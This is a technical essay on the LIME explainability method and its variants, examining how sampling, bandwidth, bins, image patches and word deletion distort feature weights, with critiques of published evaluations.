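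Drawing the sets from different parts of the neighborhood would test for real changes in direction, but it could also remove features that matter. If one set came from each side of the switch in the switching model, x₂ would have slopes of 2 and 0, and x₄ would have slopes of 0 and 5. LINEX would then give both features a weight of 0, even though the model relies on x₂ at the instance in every sense.

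LINEX was more consistent than LIME on the iris flower data. It scored 0.80 for agreement in sign and LIME scored 0.65, where 1 means the signs always agree. On medical-expenditure data, both scored 0.98. These scores are averages over five bandwidths, from 0.05√d to the default of 0.75√d, so they don't show whether LINEX helps at the default.

Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried LINEX on a financial institution's fraud-detection model. Experts found that its explanations made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases, especially the signs of the weights. For example, LINEX usually gave a negative weight to a country index for which low values mean high risk, while LIME often gave it a positive one. But the experts judged the explanations by what they knew about fraud. If the model had learned the opposite relationship for some invoices, the positive weight would have been correct.

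## How many samples to draw, and from where

Two separate errors can come between a LIME weight and the model's reliance on a feature. A run uses a finite number of samples, so its weight differs by chance from the large-sample limit. The limit itself may also differ from the kind of reliance the user has in mind. Together:

weight in one run − reliance = (weight in one run − large-sample limit) + (large-sample limit − reliance).

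The first bracket is random error, which makes repeated runs differ. It shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so drawing four times as many samples halves it. The second bracket is systematic error, which drawing more samples doesn't change.

The switching model returns 2x₂ if x₆ is negative and 5x₄ otherwise. When x₆ is −0.4, x₄ has no effect on the output, but its weight at the default settings is 2.40. With 5,000 samples, that weight has a standard deviation of only about 0.07 between runs. With 500,000 samples, the standard deviation would be about 0.007, but the weight would still be centered on 2.40. A user who repeats the run and gets the same chart each time has checked only the variation between runs, which is the smaller error here.

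Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) list stability separately from locality and fidelity in their survey of LIME variants, *Which LIME should I trust?*, but note that the three affect one another.

### What varies between runs

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, tested which features LIME picks on synthetic data with a known structure. They drew eight features uniformly between 0 and 1 and divided the data into six groups with a small decision tree that split on the first three features. Within each group, three of the eight features decided the label. They trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on the data, then ran LIME 100 times on one point from each group and recorded the top three features each time.

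Different runs picked different features, which is random error. But in three of the six groups, LIME also picked the features that the tree split on in place of the ones that decided the label there, and no number of runs would have fixed that. For one of these points, Zhang and colleagues made the sampling ten times narrower. LIME then found the three local features. The first splitting feature disappeared from the explanation for the random forest but not for the boosted trees.

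The known answer here is the rule used to generate the data, which the two models may not have learned. The published rule also seems to contain an error, because it assigns the label 1 whenever the sum of the three local features is at least zero, which is true of every point. So the experiment is better evidence that LIME's choices depend on the sampling width than that any particular choice was wrong.

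The same study shows how easily stability can be mistaken for correctness. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. LIME selected race and age with little variation between runs, and it selected the same features for two different defendants. The researchers considered the explanations trustworthy for these two reasons, but both indicate only low random error.

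Gruber, in *LIME and Sampling*, studied what makes the weights noisy. In one example with a wavy curve in a single feature, two runs with the same settings gave completely different lines, and a larger sample made them agree. On Boston house prices, Gruber repeated each explanation 100 times and found wider intervals for an extreme outlier than for an average district, and much wider ones for a decision tree than for a linear model. More samples reduced the noise in every setting. Binning gave noisier weights than drawing from a smooth estimate of each feature's distribution.

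Adding features had no clear effect on the noise. That makes sense for the R package Gruber used, because its default distance is an average over the features, so extra features don't push the proximity weights towards zero.

### Measuring stability

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores from 0 to 100 that anyone can compute by running LIME several times:

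- The **Variables Stability Index** (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If each run selects seven features and two runs share five of them, that pair scores 71.
- The **Coefficients Stability Index** (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight. For each feature, it counts how many pairs of runs have overlapping intervals, and it then averages over the features.

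The VSI is straightforward, but the CSI is harder to interpret because noisier weights have wider intervals, which overlap more easily. If the intervals are accurate and equally wide, two of them fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, whether LIME draws 100 samples or 100,000. A low CSI therefore shows that the weights vary more than the formula predicts, but weights that vary a lot can still have a high CSI.

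Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a boosted-tree model of credit risk, trained on loans from several Italian lenders. Ten runs of LIME on one applicant took about ten seconds on a laptop. With well-chosen settings, both indices were high, and the main features were a credit bureau score and the number of months with unpaid installments. With a poor choice of bandwidth and penalty, each run gave a different explanation. They acknowledge that a stable explanation may still not be close to the model. They later used both indices in OptiLIME, which balances stability against R².

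Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) addressed the same concern with a rule for when to stop sampling. Their method, S-LIME (unrelated to Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME), selects features one at a time. Before each selection, it tests whether a fresh set of samples would put the same feature first. The test uses the central limit theorem, which describes how an average varies from one sample to the next. If the gap between the two leading features is too small compared with the noise, S-LIME draws more samples and tests again.

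Sampling until a test can separate the features directs effort where it is needed, but near-ties require many samples. Halving the gap between two features quadruples the number needed to separate them. The test also doesn't detect systematic error. In the switching model, a few hundred samples are enough to put x₄ reliably ahead of x₂, so the rule would stop early with the two features in the wrong order for explaining this output.

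### When the sign flips

A change of sign is worse than a change of size. Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, in *SLICE*, found image patches that LIME marked as evidence for a class in one run and against it in another. They measure this with sign entropy,

H = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the patch gets a positive weight. The entropy is 0 if the sign never changes, 1 if it is a coin flip, and 0.72 if the weight is positive 80% of the time.

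SLICE has two parts. The first resamples the perturbed images 10,000 times, refits the surrogate each time, and drops every patch whose sign entropy is above zero. It repeats this with the remaining patches until no more are dropped. The second part blurs a patch instead of blanking it out, so the altered images stay closer to the original. SLICE picks the blur strength that gives the linear surrogate its best fit.

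Bora and colleagues ran SLICE and LIME 20 times on each of 100 photos, with two image classifiers. SLICE was far more consistent in sign and rank, although the rank score gives nearly 90% of its weight to the top patch. SLICE also took about four times as long. With the slower classifier, it took 89 seconds per image, while LIME took 19.

They then removed patches in order of importance and measured how the output changed. They estimated a 32% to 41% chance that a LIME explanation would score below zero, meaning that the output moved the wrong way overall, and a zero chance for SLICE. This tests the model's behavior, not just fit, but it favored SLICE because the removed patches were blurred, as in SLICE's own samples, while LIME had learned from blanked-out patches. They did not test either method on a model whose reliance on particular features was known in advance.

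Dropping a patch because its sign is uncertain also treats a patch with no effect the same as one with a small effect that the sample was too small to detect.

### GLIME: moving the proximity weights into the sampling

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *Glime*, traced LIME's instability on images to tiny proximity weights. In their formula, a copy of the image with k patches replaced has the weight

π = exp(−k/σ²),

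where σ is the bandwidth. Most of LIME's copies lose about half of their patches. If an image has 20 patches and σ is 0.5, such a copy has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The copies that matter are mainly those with at most one patch missing, and only about one copy in 50,000 is like that. A run of 2,000 samples will probably contain none.

The fit then depends on whichever few copies are least altered, and these differ from run to run. The weighted errors also add up to almost zero, so the ridge penalty dominates and pulls all the feature weights towards zero, as it does for tabular data at narrow bandwidths.

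GLIME's solution is to draw the important copies more often instead of giving them more weight. Suppose LIME draws a copy z with probability P(z), and let Z be the average proximity weight. GLIME draws the copy with probability

P̃(z) = π(z)·P(z) / Z

and counts every sample equally. For any quantity g that depends on the copy,

E_P[π(z)·g(z)] = Z · E_P̃[g(z)],

where the subscript shows which distribution the average is over. The surrogate's squared error is such a quantity. The two methods therefore minimize the same function, apart from the constant Z and the penalty, and their weights settle on the same limit.

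The new distribution is easy to sample from, because π is a product with one factor per patch. GLIME-Binomial, the version that matches LIME, keeps each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)). For an image with 20 patches:

| σ | LIME: weight of a copy with half its patches missing | GLIME-Binomial: chance of replacing a given patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.00001% |
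| 0.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 27% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 49% |

At σ = 0.5, 2,000 samples from GLIME-Binomial would include about 36 copies in which any given patch is missing, and nearly all of these copies would be close to the original.

The penalized fits would match exactly only if the penalty were divided by Z, which would bring the shrinkage back. The gain comes from leaving the penalty at its usual size while the errors count in full.

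Tan and colleagues tested GLIME on 100 ImageNet photos with two image classifiers. They compared the top 20 patches from ten runs using the Jaccard index, the number of patches two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At σ = 0.25, LIME scored only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, while GLIME became stable with 200 to 400. Turning off LIME's proximity weights made it more stable at small bandwidths, which supports their diagnosis. Turning off the penalty helped only a little.

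They also proved upper bounds on the number of samples each method needs to get close to its limit. The bound for LIME grows exponentially with the number of patches, while the one for GLIME-Binomial grows much more slowly. Because these are upper bounds, LIME may need fewer samples. For LIME without a regularization penalty, *What does LIME really see in images?* gives a bound that grows with the seventh power of the number of patches, which isn't exponential but is still far too large to be of practical use.

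Much of this may not apply to the LIME package as people use it. The package's default bandwidth for images is also 0.25, but with its cosine distance, a copy with half its patches missing still has a weight of 0.50. Tan and colleagues' formula gives such a copy of a 40-patch image about the same weight, 0.45, at σ = 5. At that bandwidth, they found LIME about equally stable with or without its proximity weights.

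The formula also makes the result at σ = 0.25 puzzling. GLIME-Binomial would replace a given patch only once in about nine million copies, so a few hundred samples would all be identical to the original photo. Any method is stable when it gets the same data every time. Perhaps the experiments used a milder scale than the formula implies.

### A stable weight can be stably wrong

GLIME-Binomial has the same large-sample limit as LIME, so it has the same systematic error. In the switching model, with a bandwidth of 0.5 and 5,000 samples, the ridge penalty leaves about 66% of each LIME weight. Moving the proximity weights into the sampling would leave 99.9%. The weight of x₄ would then settle close to its limit of 0.96, although x₄ has no effect on this output.

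Other versions of GLIME do change the limit. GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the input instead of replacing patches, so its weights no longer depend on a replacement color and behave more like local slopes. Tan and colleagues report that these versions fit the model better near the original photo, but the best-fitting radius was larger than σ and varied with the type of noise. A user therefore can't infer the size of the explained region directly from the bandwidth. The evidence for these versions also covers fit and stability, not whether their weights match what a model is known to rely on.

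### Combinations that the data never contain

Systematic error also depends on where the samples come from. LIME for tables draws each feature separately, so its samples lose the correlations in the training data. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, so that each row falls in the same quarter of both. Real rows then occupy 4 of the 16 combinations of bins, and three quarters of LIME's samples fall in the other 12. With three such features, only one sample in 16 has a combination found in the data. A model may behave differently on these samples than on real rows.

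Gruber raises this risk but never had a problem with it, and suggests that most commonly used models are well behaved where data are sparse. This is reassuring for smooth models, but it is one analyst's experience.

Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, measured how LIME's perturbed samples differ from the training data for text and images. For text, they trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. For each of 717 test posts, they compared n perturbed samples with the n most similar training posts. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether any smooth function has a different average on two sets, and applied it separately to the inputs and the classifier's outputs.

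| n | Posts with a significant difference in inputs | Posts with a significant difference in outputs | Input statistic | Input statistic ÷ n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 100% | 72% | 5.56 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% | 24.77 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 87.35 | 0.17 |

On ImageNet photos, every comparison found a difference in both inputs and outputs, even at the smallest n of 50.

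The last column suggests that the divergence does not grow with the number of samples, contrary to what Akhavan Rahnama and Boström conclude. The gap per sample hardly changes for text until it falls at the end, and for images it is 0.13 at every n. The statistic seems to include a factor of n, and larger samples make the same difference easier to detect.

The comparison also has a built-in difference, because LIME's samples are all pieces of one post, while the neighbors are other posts with their own words. Even natural edits of a single post would probably fail this test. The mismatch is even greater for photos, because the comparison set was a random selection of other images from the predicted class. The differences in outputs matter more, because they show that LIME learns from a different range of predictions than the classifier makes on similar real posts. In some cases, a larger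 shift went with a poorer fit.

The study doesn't cover tables, but Rahnama later illustrated the tabular case with two features of the iris flower data and 20 samples. LIME's samples lay visibly further from the instance than the 20 real data points nearest to it. The earlier study proposes drawing real cases near the instance instead of altering the instance's features.

### True to the model or true to the data

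Whether unrealistic samples are a fault depends on what an explanation should describe. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the instance is (0.9, 0.9). Here are two models that give the same output, x₁, on every real row. The table shows the weights of x₁ and x₂ at a wide bandwidth, first with LIME's independent draws and then with real rows as the samples:

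| Model | Independent draws | Real rows |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.50 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.92 and 0.42 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

With real rows, the two features always have the same code, so the surrogate can't separate their effects and the ridge penalty splits the weight evenly.

People who want an explanation to be true to the model would cite the first row, because the model ignores x₂ and only samples in which x₁ and x₂ vary separately can reveal this. The guarantee that unused features get zero weight depends on the independent draws.

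The second row is a problem for anyone who wants the explanation to be true to the data. The two models treat every real case identically, yet LIME explains them differently. The 0.42 for x₂ comes entirely from samples that never occur in the data, so it is useless to a doctor who wants to know what the model has learned about patients.

No way of sampling can make an explanation true to both the data and the model. The models x₁ and x₂ are indistinguishable on real data, so an explanation that is true to the data must treat them alike and therefore can't be true to the model, which requires telling them apart.

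All three senses of reliance in the first section concern how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. They describe the model itself, so an auditor should keep the independent draws. The second model's odd behavior matters only if x₁ and x₂ can differ. Two measurements of the same thing will differ as soon as one instrument fails, but features that are equal by definition never will.

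Most correlations are weaker than this, so a compromise is possible. DLIME, for example, uses only training rows from a cluster near the instance. Its explanations don't vary between runs, but Visani and colleagues warn that the fit may be bad where there are few rows. CALIME generates rows that follow estimated causal links between the features, which requires a reference dataset and accurate estimates.

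R² is usually computed on the same kind of samples used to fit the surrogate, so changing the samples also changes the test. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene replaced LIME's linear surrogate with decision trees and random forests and tried five sampling distributions. Some combinations reached an R² close to 1, which may mean that the surrogate describes the model better or that the new samples are easier to fit.

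### LEMON: samples from a ball around the instance

LEMON draws its samples inside a ball centered on the instance, in the features' own values and without bins. It picks a random direction and then a random distance. If d is the number of features, the distance r has a probability density proportional to

K(r) · r^(d−1),

where K is the proximity weight at that distance. The second factor is there because a ball has more room further out. Like GLIME, LEMON therefore puts the proximity weights into the sampling and counts every sample equally.

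Samples drawn uniformly from a ball are less local than they might seem. With 15 features, half of them lie in the outer 5% of the radius, and if the proximity weight is the same everywhere in the ball, they count as much as samples near the center.

LEMON is one of the few remedies that have been tested against known correct weights. The classifiers in the test labeled everything inside a box or a sphere as positive, and the instance being explained was on the surface, at a point where only the first feature should matter. Explanations were scored by the cosine similarity between the surrogate's weights and the correct ones. At the narrow bandwidths tested, LIME's weights became less accurate once there were 10 to 20 features, and with a 15-feature box it gave weight to many features that were irrelevant at that point. LEMON's weights stayed close to the correct ones at every number of features.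 This is good evidence that LEMON recovers the direction of a simple boundary, but a single flat surface is about the easiest shape to recover.

The test on real data measured only how closely each method fit the model's outputs. Across three medical and wine datasets, three kinds of model and six bandwidths, LEMON's typical error was about half of LIME's. But the evaluation points came from the ball LEMON samples from, so LIME was tested in a region where it had drawn few samples.

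LEMON doesn't restore the correlations either, because it picks the direction of each step at random. At wide bandwidths, it can also place points far outside the real data. In the breast cancer data, real rows were on average about 490 units from the instance, while the evaluation points at LIME's default bandwidth were about 2,400 units away.

### ABLE: pairs of points on either side of the boundary

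Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, argue that a classifier's decision is best explained at its boundary. Laugel and colleagues made the same case for moving the samples. ABLE works in three steps:

1. It draws 150 points close to the instance.
2. For each point, it searches for a very small change that flips the predicted class, and then for a small change that flips it back. This gives two points that lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary.
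3. It fits a logistic regression to all the pairs and reports the coefficients.

Khadka and colleagues compared ABLE with LIME and three variants on six datasets, with three neural networks per dataset. The table shows averages over the 18 combinations. Stability here is the Jaccard index between the top five features before and after a small change to the instance.

| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
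| ABLE, most accurate version | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ABLE, queries only | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| CALIME | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| GLIME | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.88 |

The R² figures aren't directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues evaluated each method on points from its own neighborhood. ABLE's neighborhood is tiny, with a radius of 0.2 on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and many models are nearly linear over such a short distance. The versions of ABLE with the highest R² also need the model's gradients, so they don't work on a black box.

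GLIME's R² is higher than LIME's on images, but not on the tabular data here. This may be because LIME's default bandwidth for tables produces few tiny proximity weights, which leaves GLIME little to correct.

None of these tests used a model whose reliance on each feature was known, and it is easy to find a case where ABLE would fail. One is the classifier that labels a machine as safe only between 30 and 50 degrees. For an instance at 45, all the pairs gather around 50, and temperature correctly gets a negative coefficient. For an instance at exactly 40, about half of the nearby points lead to the boundary at 30 and half to the one at 50. The two groups of pairs cancel out, so temperature gets a coefficient near zero, as it does in LIME.

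### LIME-LLM: fluent rewrites instead of deleted words

Deleting words from a sentence often leaves text that no one would write. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps. For each sample, the method chooses which words to keep and which to replace. The language model must copy the kept words exactly and write a fluent sentence around them. The surrogate's input still records only which of the original words remain.

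LIME-LLM uses just 20 samples per text. A language model writes half of them to preserve the predicted label and half to change it. This is more controlled than free paraphrasing, which changes many words at once and makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

Mihaila and colleagues explained predictions on 150 texts by classifiers built on BERT, an older type of language model, and compared the resulting weights with the words that people had marked as important. They scored the match as the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, which is 0.5 for a random ranking.

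| Method | Movie reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |

LIME's scores are suspiciously low. Reversing its ranking would give 0.664 on the posts and 0.745 on the sentences, both better than LIME-LLM's scores. One possible reason is that the LIME package explains class 1 by default. In the usual coding of these datasets, class 1 means a positive review, a normal post or a grammatical sentence. The test included equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, but no normal posts or grammatical sentences. If Mihaila and colleagues kept the default, the weights would have had the wrong sign for half of the reviews and all of the other texts, which matches the pattern in the scores. This is a guess, but it would undermine the comparison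 with LIME. Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default bandwidth as 0.75, although the default for text is 25.

Scoring an explanation by its agreement with people differs from checking it against the features a model is known to rely on. If a classifier had learned to rely on an irrelevant word, a correct explanation would highlight that word and get a lower agreement score.

The design may also favor words that people find important. When LIME-LLM generates samples meant to change the label, it tends to replace words that already look influential, such as strongly emotional ones. The prediction then tends to flip in samples without those words, so the surrogate gives them weight even if another part of the rewrite caused the flip. Training a classifier to depend on a meaningless word, much as Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to depend on snow in wolf photos, would show whether fluent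 rewrites can reveal a cue that neither people nor a language model would expect.

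## How bins, words and image patches change the weights

LIME assigns each weight to a unit, such as "income is in this range", "this word is present" or "this patch is visible", regardless of how it draws its samples. The model itself takes an exact income, a whole text or a grid of pixels, and LIME creates the units for the explanation. Changing the units can change the weights for the same prediction, and a feature the model relies on can disappear from the explanation.

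### Four bins or five

For example, a linear model might multiply one feature by a coefficient *a*, with the feature's values spread evenly between −10 and 10 and the instance at 0.5. For a linear model, the LIME weight is *a* times the gap between the feature's mean in the instance's bin and the average of its means in the other bins.

With four bins, the means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The instance is in the third bin, so

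weight = a · (2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3) = 3.33a.

With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The instance is in the middle bin, so

weight = a · (0 − (−8 − 4 + 4 + 8)/4) = 0.

The feature vanishes from the explanation, however large a is. Garreau and von Luxburg saw this happen with a linear model of ten features, each spread evenly between −10 and 10. They ran LIME 100 times with each number of bins, and going from four bins to five brought all ten weights close to zero. They consider this a flaw because changing the bins shouldn't erase a meaningful feature.

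Which answer is wrong depends on the sense of reliance. The local slope is a, and neither number of bins gives it. The replacement effect is 0.5a, because the feature averages zero over the data and the instance is only 0.5 above that. By this standard, the zero from five bins is much closer than the 3.33a from four:

| Number of bins | Instance's bin | Weight ÷ a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.3 to 3.3 | 0 |
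| 4 (default) | 0 to 5 | 3.33 |
| 5 | −2 to 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 1.11 |
| 11 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.51 |
| *Replacement effect* | | *0.5* |

For a linear model, the weight approaches the replacement effect as the bins get narrower, but it also gets noisier. With 100 bins, only one sample in 100 lands in the instance's bin for a given feature, which makes the weight roughly four times as noisy as with four bins.

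### Opposite explanations for near neighbors

Now let a be 1, keep the default four bins, and move the instance:

| Instance | Output of the model | LIME weight | Output of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.33 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.33 | 2.5 |

The first two inputs are almost identical and get opposite explanations. The last two are far apart and get the same one.

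The same thing happens with any black box. Apart from sampling noise, all instances in one cell share an explanation, because LIME uses only their bins. The surrogate therefore gives one output for the whole cell, so it can match the black box throughout the cell only if the black box is constant there. When an instance crosses a bin edge, its weights can change abruptly. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest this may be why other researchers found LIME unstable for similar inputs.

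Suppose a loan model's score rises steadily with age and the median applicant is 37. Two applicants are identical except that one is 37 and the other is 38. LIME shows a negative bar for the first, labeled "28 < age <= 37", and a positive bar for the second, labeled "37 < age <= 48". Each bar correctly compares the applicant's age range with the others. But if the applicants compare their charts, they will probably conclude that the model treats age in opposite ways for each of them.

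### Credit for lining up with a distant region

A region where the output is high can affect the weights of instances far away from it. Consider a model of two features that returns 1 in a single cell and 0 everywhere else. With four bins and the package's default bandwidth, the formulas of Garreau and von Luxburg give:

| Position of the instance | LIME weights of x₁ and x₂ | Replacement effects of x₁ and x₂ |
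|---|---|---|
| In the high cell | 0.34 and 0.34 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Same bin as the high cell for x₁ only | 0.22 and −0.11 | 0 and −0.25 |
| Different bins for both | −0.07 and −0.07 | 0 and 0 |

In the middle row, changing x₁ alone would not affect the output, but LIME still gives x₁ almost two thirds of the weight it has inside the high cell. This happens because LIME also varies x₂, so some samples that keep the instance's bin for x₁ land in the high cell. The instance would reach that cell only if x₂ changed, yet x₂ gets the shorter bar.

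The distance to the high cell along x₂ makes no difference, because the codes record only whether a sample left the instance's bin. This is why LIME gave the first feature a high weight for the decision tree trained on a single bump, even at distant points that lined up with the bump. Garreau and von Luxburg found the same artifacts for a smooth bump with ten bins per feature, so finer bins don't remove them.

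### Cuts that follow the model

Quartile cuts are based on the distribution of the data, so they can miss the point where the model's behavior changes. When the switching model changed formulas at −0.3, no bandwidth helped, because the model used both formulas within the instance's bin. A cut at −0.3 would separate the formulas, and a narrow bandwidth would then give the inactive feature a weight of zero.

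Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, propose finding such cuts with a decision tree trained on the black-box model's outputs. They compared trees with quartile bins on four datasets, measuring how much the target varied within each box. On Boston house prices, a tree needed 80 boxes to do better than the 441 quartile boxes. On a diabetes dataset, it needed 224 to do better than 428. The comparison favored the trees because Sokol and Flach fitted and scored them on the same data. They also used the true labels instead of a model's outputs, so the test shows that trees make more uniform boxes, but not that the resulting LIME weights are better.

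The Python package has a related option, "entropy", which places the cuts with a small decision tree for each feature. The user supplies the labels for these trees and can use the black box's own predictions.

Even with better cuts, all bins other than the instance's own share the code 0, so only their average output affects the weight, and that average depends on how many samples each bin gets. In the four-bin example above, doubling the number of samples in the top bin would lower the weight from 3.33a to 1.25a even if the model stayed the same. Sokol and Flach point out that someone could manipulate an explanation this way. They recommend also using a decision tree as the surrogate, which keeps a separate value for each box and gives the user rules instead of a bar chart.

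### What LIME recovers from images

*What does LIME really see in images?* works out LIME's weights for two models simple enough to check. One is a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape is present and LIME replaces hidden patches with black. If the whole shape lies inside one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1 and all the others get 0, which is correct.

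If the shape extends over m patches, hiding any one of them brings the output to 0. With one of these patches visible, the output is 1 only if the other m − 1 are visible too, and each of them is visible half the time. At a wide bandwidth, the weight of each patch is therefore

βⱼ = 1 / 2^(m−1).

*What does LIME really see in images?* confirmed this on handwritten digits and describes the importance as evenly divided among the patches. But the total can change with the number of patches. Two patches get 0.5 each, for a total of 1, while five get about 0.06 each, for a total of 0.31. A finer segmentation makes the same detector look less important. A single pixel of the shape in a neighboring patch is enough to halve the main patch's weight.

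The other model is linear, with a coefficient λᵤ for each pixel u. The weight of a patch is then

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ · (pixel value − replacement value), summed over the pixels in the patch,

at any bandwidth. If the replacement is black, a patch that is already black gets a weight of zero, however large its coefficients are.

By default, the package replaces a patch with its average color, which can hide much more. If a model returns the picture's average brightness, this replacement leaves the output unchanged, so every patch gets a weight of zero even though the model uses every pixel. With black as the replacement, each patch's weight is its share of the total brightness.

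### The color of a missing patch

The same weakness appears with real photos. Sokol and Flach used a network that classified a photo as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. When they filled all patches but one with their average colors, the probability was still 77%. When they filled them with black instead, it dropped to 9%. The average colors preserve a coarse version of the photo in which the network could still recognize the dog.

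On 100 photos, Sokol and Flach compared filling hidden patches with their average color, with six fixed colors and with random ones. The average color changed the predictions least, and the gap between it and the other colors grew as the patches got smaller. They advise against using the average color.

A fixed color removes more information, but it also adds a new pattern to the image. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches at random and found that a convolutional network shifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". With a quarter of the image hidden, the network's predictions were mostly unrelated to what remained. LIME hides about half of the patches in a typical sample, so its weights may partly measure how the network reacts to a checkered pattern.

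Jain and colleagues then ran LIME with eight different replacement colors. For the convolutional network, the top patches under one color matched those under another barely more often than random selections would. Sokol and Flach found that fixed colors all reduce the predicted probability by similar amounts. Both findings can hold, because two colors can have the same average effect even if LIME ranks different patches highest under each.

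Jain and colleagues avoided choosing a color for hidden pieces of an image by using a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of separate pieces. They removed the hidden pieces from the input, and the network's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. LIME's explanations then identified patches that mattered more to this network than random patches did. But this method requires a suitable network and control over how it processes its input. Someone who can only submit images doesn't have that control.

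### Patches for scanned documents

Patches based on color and texture work poorly on documents because they cut across lines of text. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network on scanned documents and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared LIME's usual segmentation methods with grids and boxes drawn around the text. The insertion score measures how confident the network becomes as the patches reappear in order of importance.

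| Units | Rank agreement between runs | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift (LIME's default) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SLIC, another superpixel method | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Text boxes, with the rest of the page as one patch | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Text boxes, with a 30 × 10 grid for the rest | 0.62 | 0.27 |

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the improvement to units that follow the document's structure, but the number of units probably matters at least as much. A plain 4 × 4 grid, which doesn't follow the text, gives the most consistent explanations, while adding a fine grid to the text boxes makes explanations much less consistent. The text boxes' score of 0.76 may also depend on the background staying visible, because it drops to 0.18 when the background becomes a patch that LIME can black out.

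The other finding is stronger evidence for text boxes. Networks trained on this collection are known to rely on identification codes printed on the pages. The document-based units revealed this reliance, which the usual superpixels often hid.

### Words

Text has a practical advantage, since LIME can delete a word without choosing something to put in its place. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* studies models that check whether certain words are present. If the output is 1 only when m particular words all appear, its formulas imply a weight for each of them of about

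βⱼ = 6 / ((m + 1)(m + 2))

for a long document at a wide bandwidth. The other words get weights near zero.

| Units the rule requires | Weight of each word | Weight of each image patch | Effect of removing just one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 1 |

The weights fall more slowly for words because LIME varies how many words it deletes, so some samples keep nearly the whole text.

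One of the models in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a review with all three words, the formula gives 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. Each word's deletion effect is zero, because deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1. LIME's averages are more useful here, because they identify the words the model uses and give the most weight to "food", which is sufficient by itself.

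For linear models, a word's LIME weight is 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and TF-IDF score. The two would be equal if the scores were not rescaled when LIME deletes words. In the usual setup, the squares of a document's scores add up to 1, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain. If the deleted words account for half of that sum, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.42.

By default, LIME deletes all copies of a word together, so in "good food but not good service" the word "good" gets one weight for two opposite uses. The package has a setting that treats each copy separately, but it replaces words with a placeholder, which brings back the problem of choosing a replacement. LIME also can't give a weight to a word that isn't in the text, so if a model rejects an application because it lacks the word "insured", the chart won't show that.

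### Turning the bins off

For tables, the user can turn binning off and avoid units altogether. In the example with values between −10 and 10, the linear feature then gets a weight of 5.77a at every instance, because the package reports slopes per standard deviation of the training data, which is 5.77 here. The weight no longer vanishes in the middle of the range or changes sign at zero, and a positive bar means that raising the feature raises the output, as most readers assume.

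With binning off, the package by default centers its samples on the training mean rather than on the instance, so the explanation still isn't local. With ten features and the default bandwidth, the proximity weights shift the center of the weighted sample only 15% of the way towards the instance. Suppose the model returns x², where x is measured in standard deviations from its mean, and the instance is at x = 2. The slope there is 4, but the LIME weight is 0.6. A separate setting, *sample_around_instance*, centers the samples on the instance and gives the correct slope.

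Without bins, the user can't compare ranges. For the classifier that labels a machine as safe only between 30 and 50 degrees, a slope fitted around 40 is zero. If the readings are spread evenly between 20 and 60, quartile bins give "30 < temperature <= 40" a weight of 0.67, which correctly shows that this range is safer than the others on average. *LIMEtree* (2020) calls LIME without units such as these bins "a fragile procedure" for tables, because the weights describe raw features instead of concepts a person chose.

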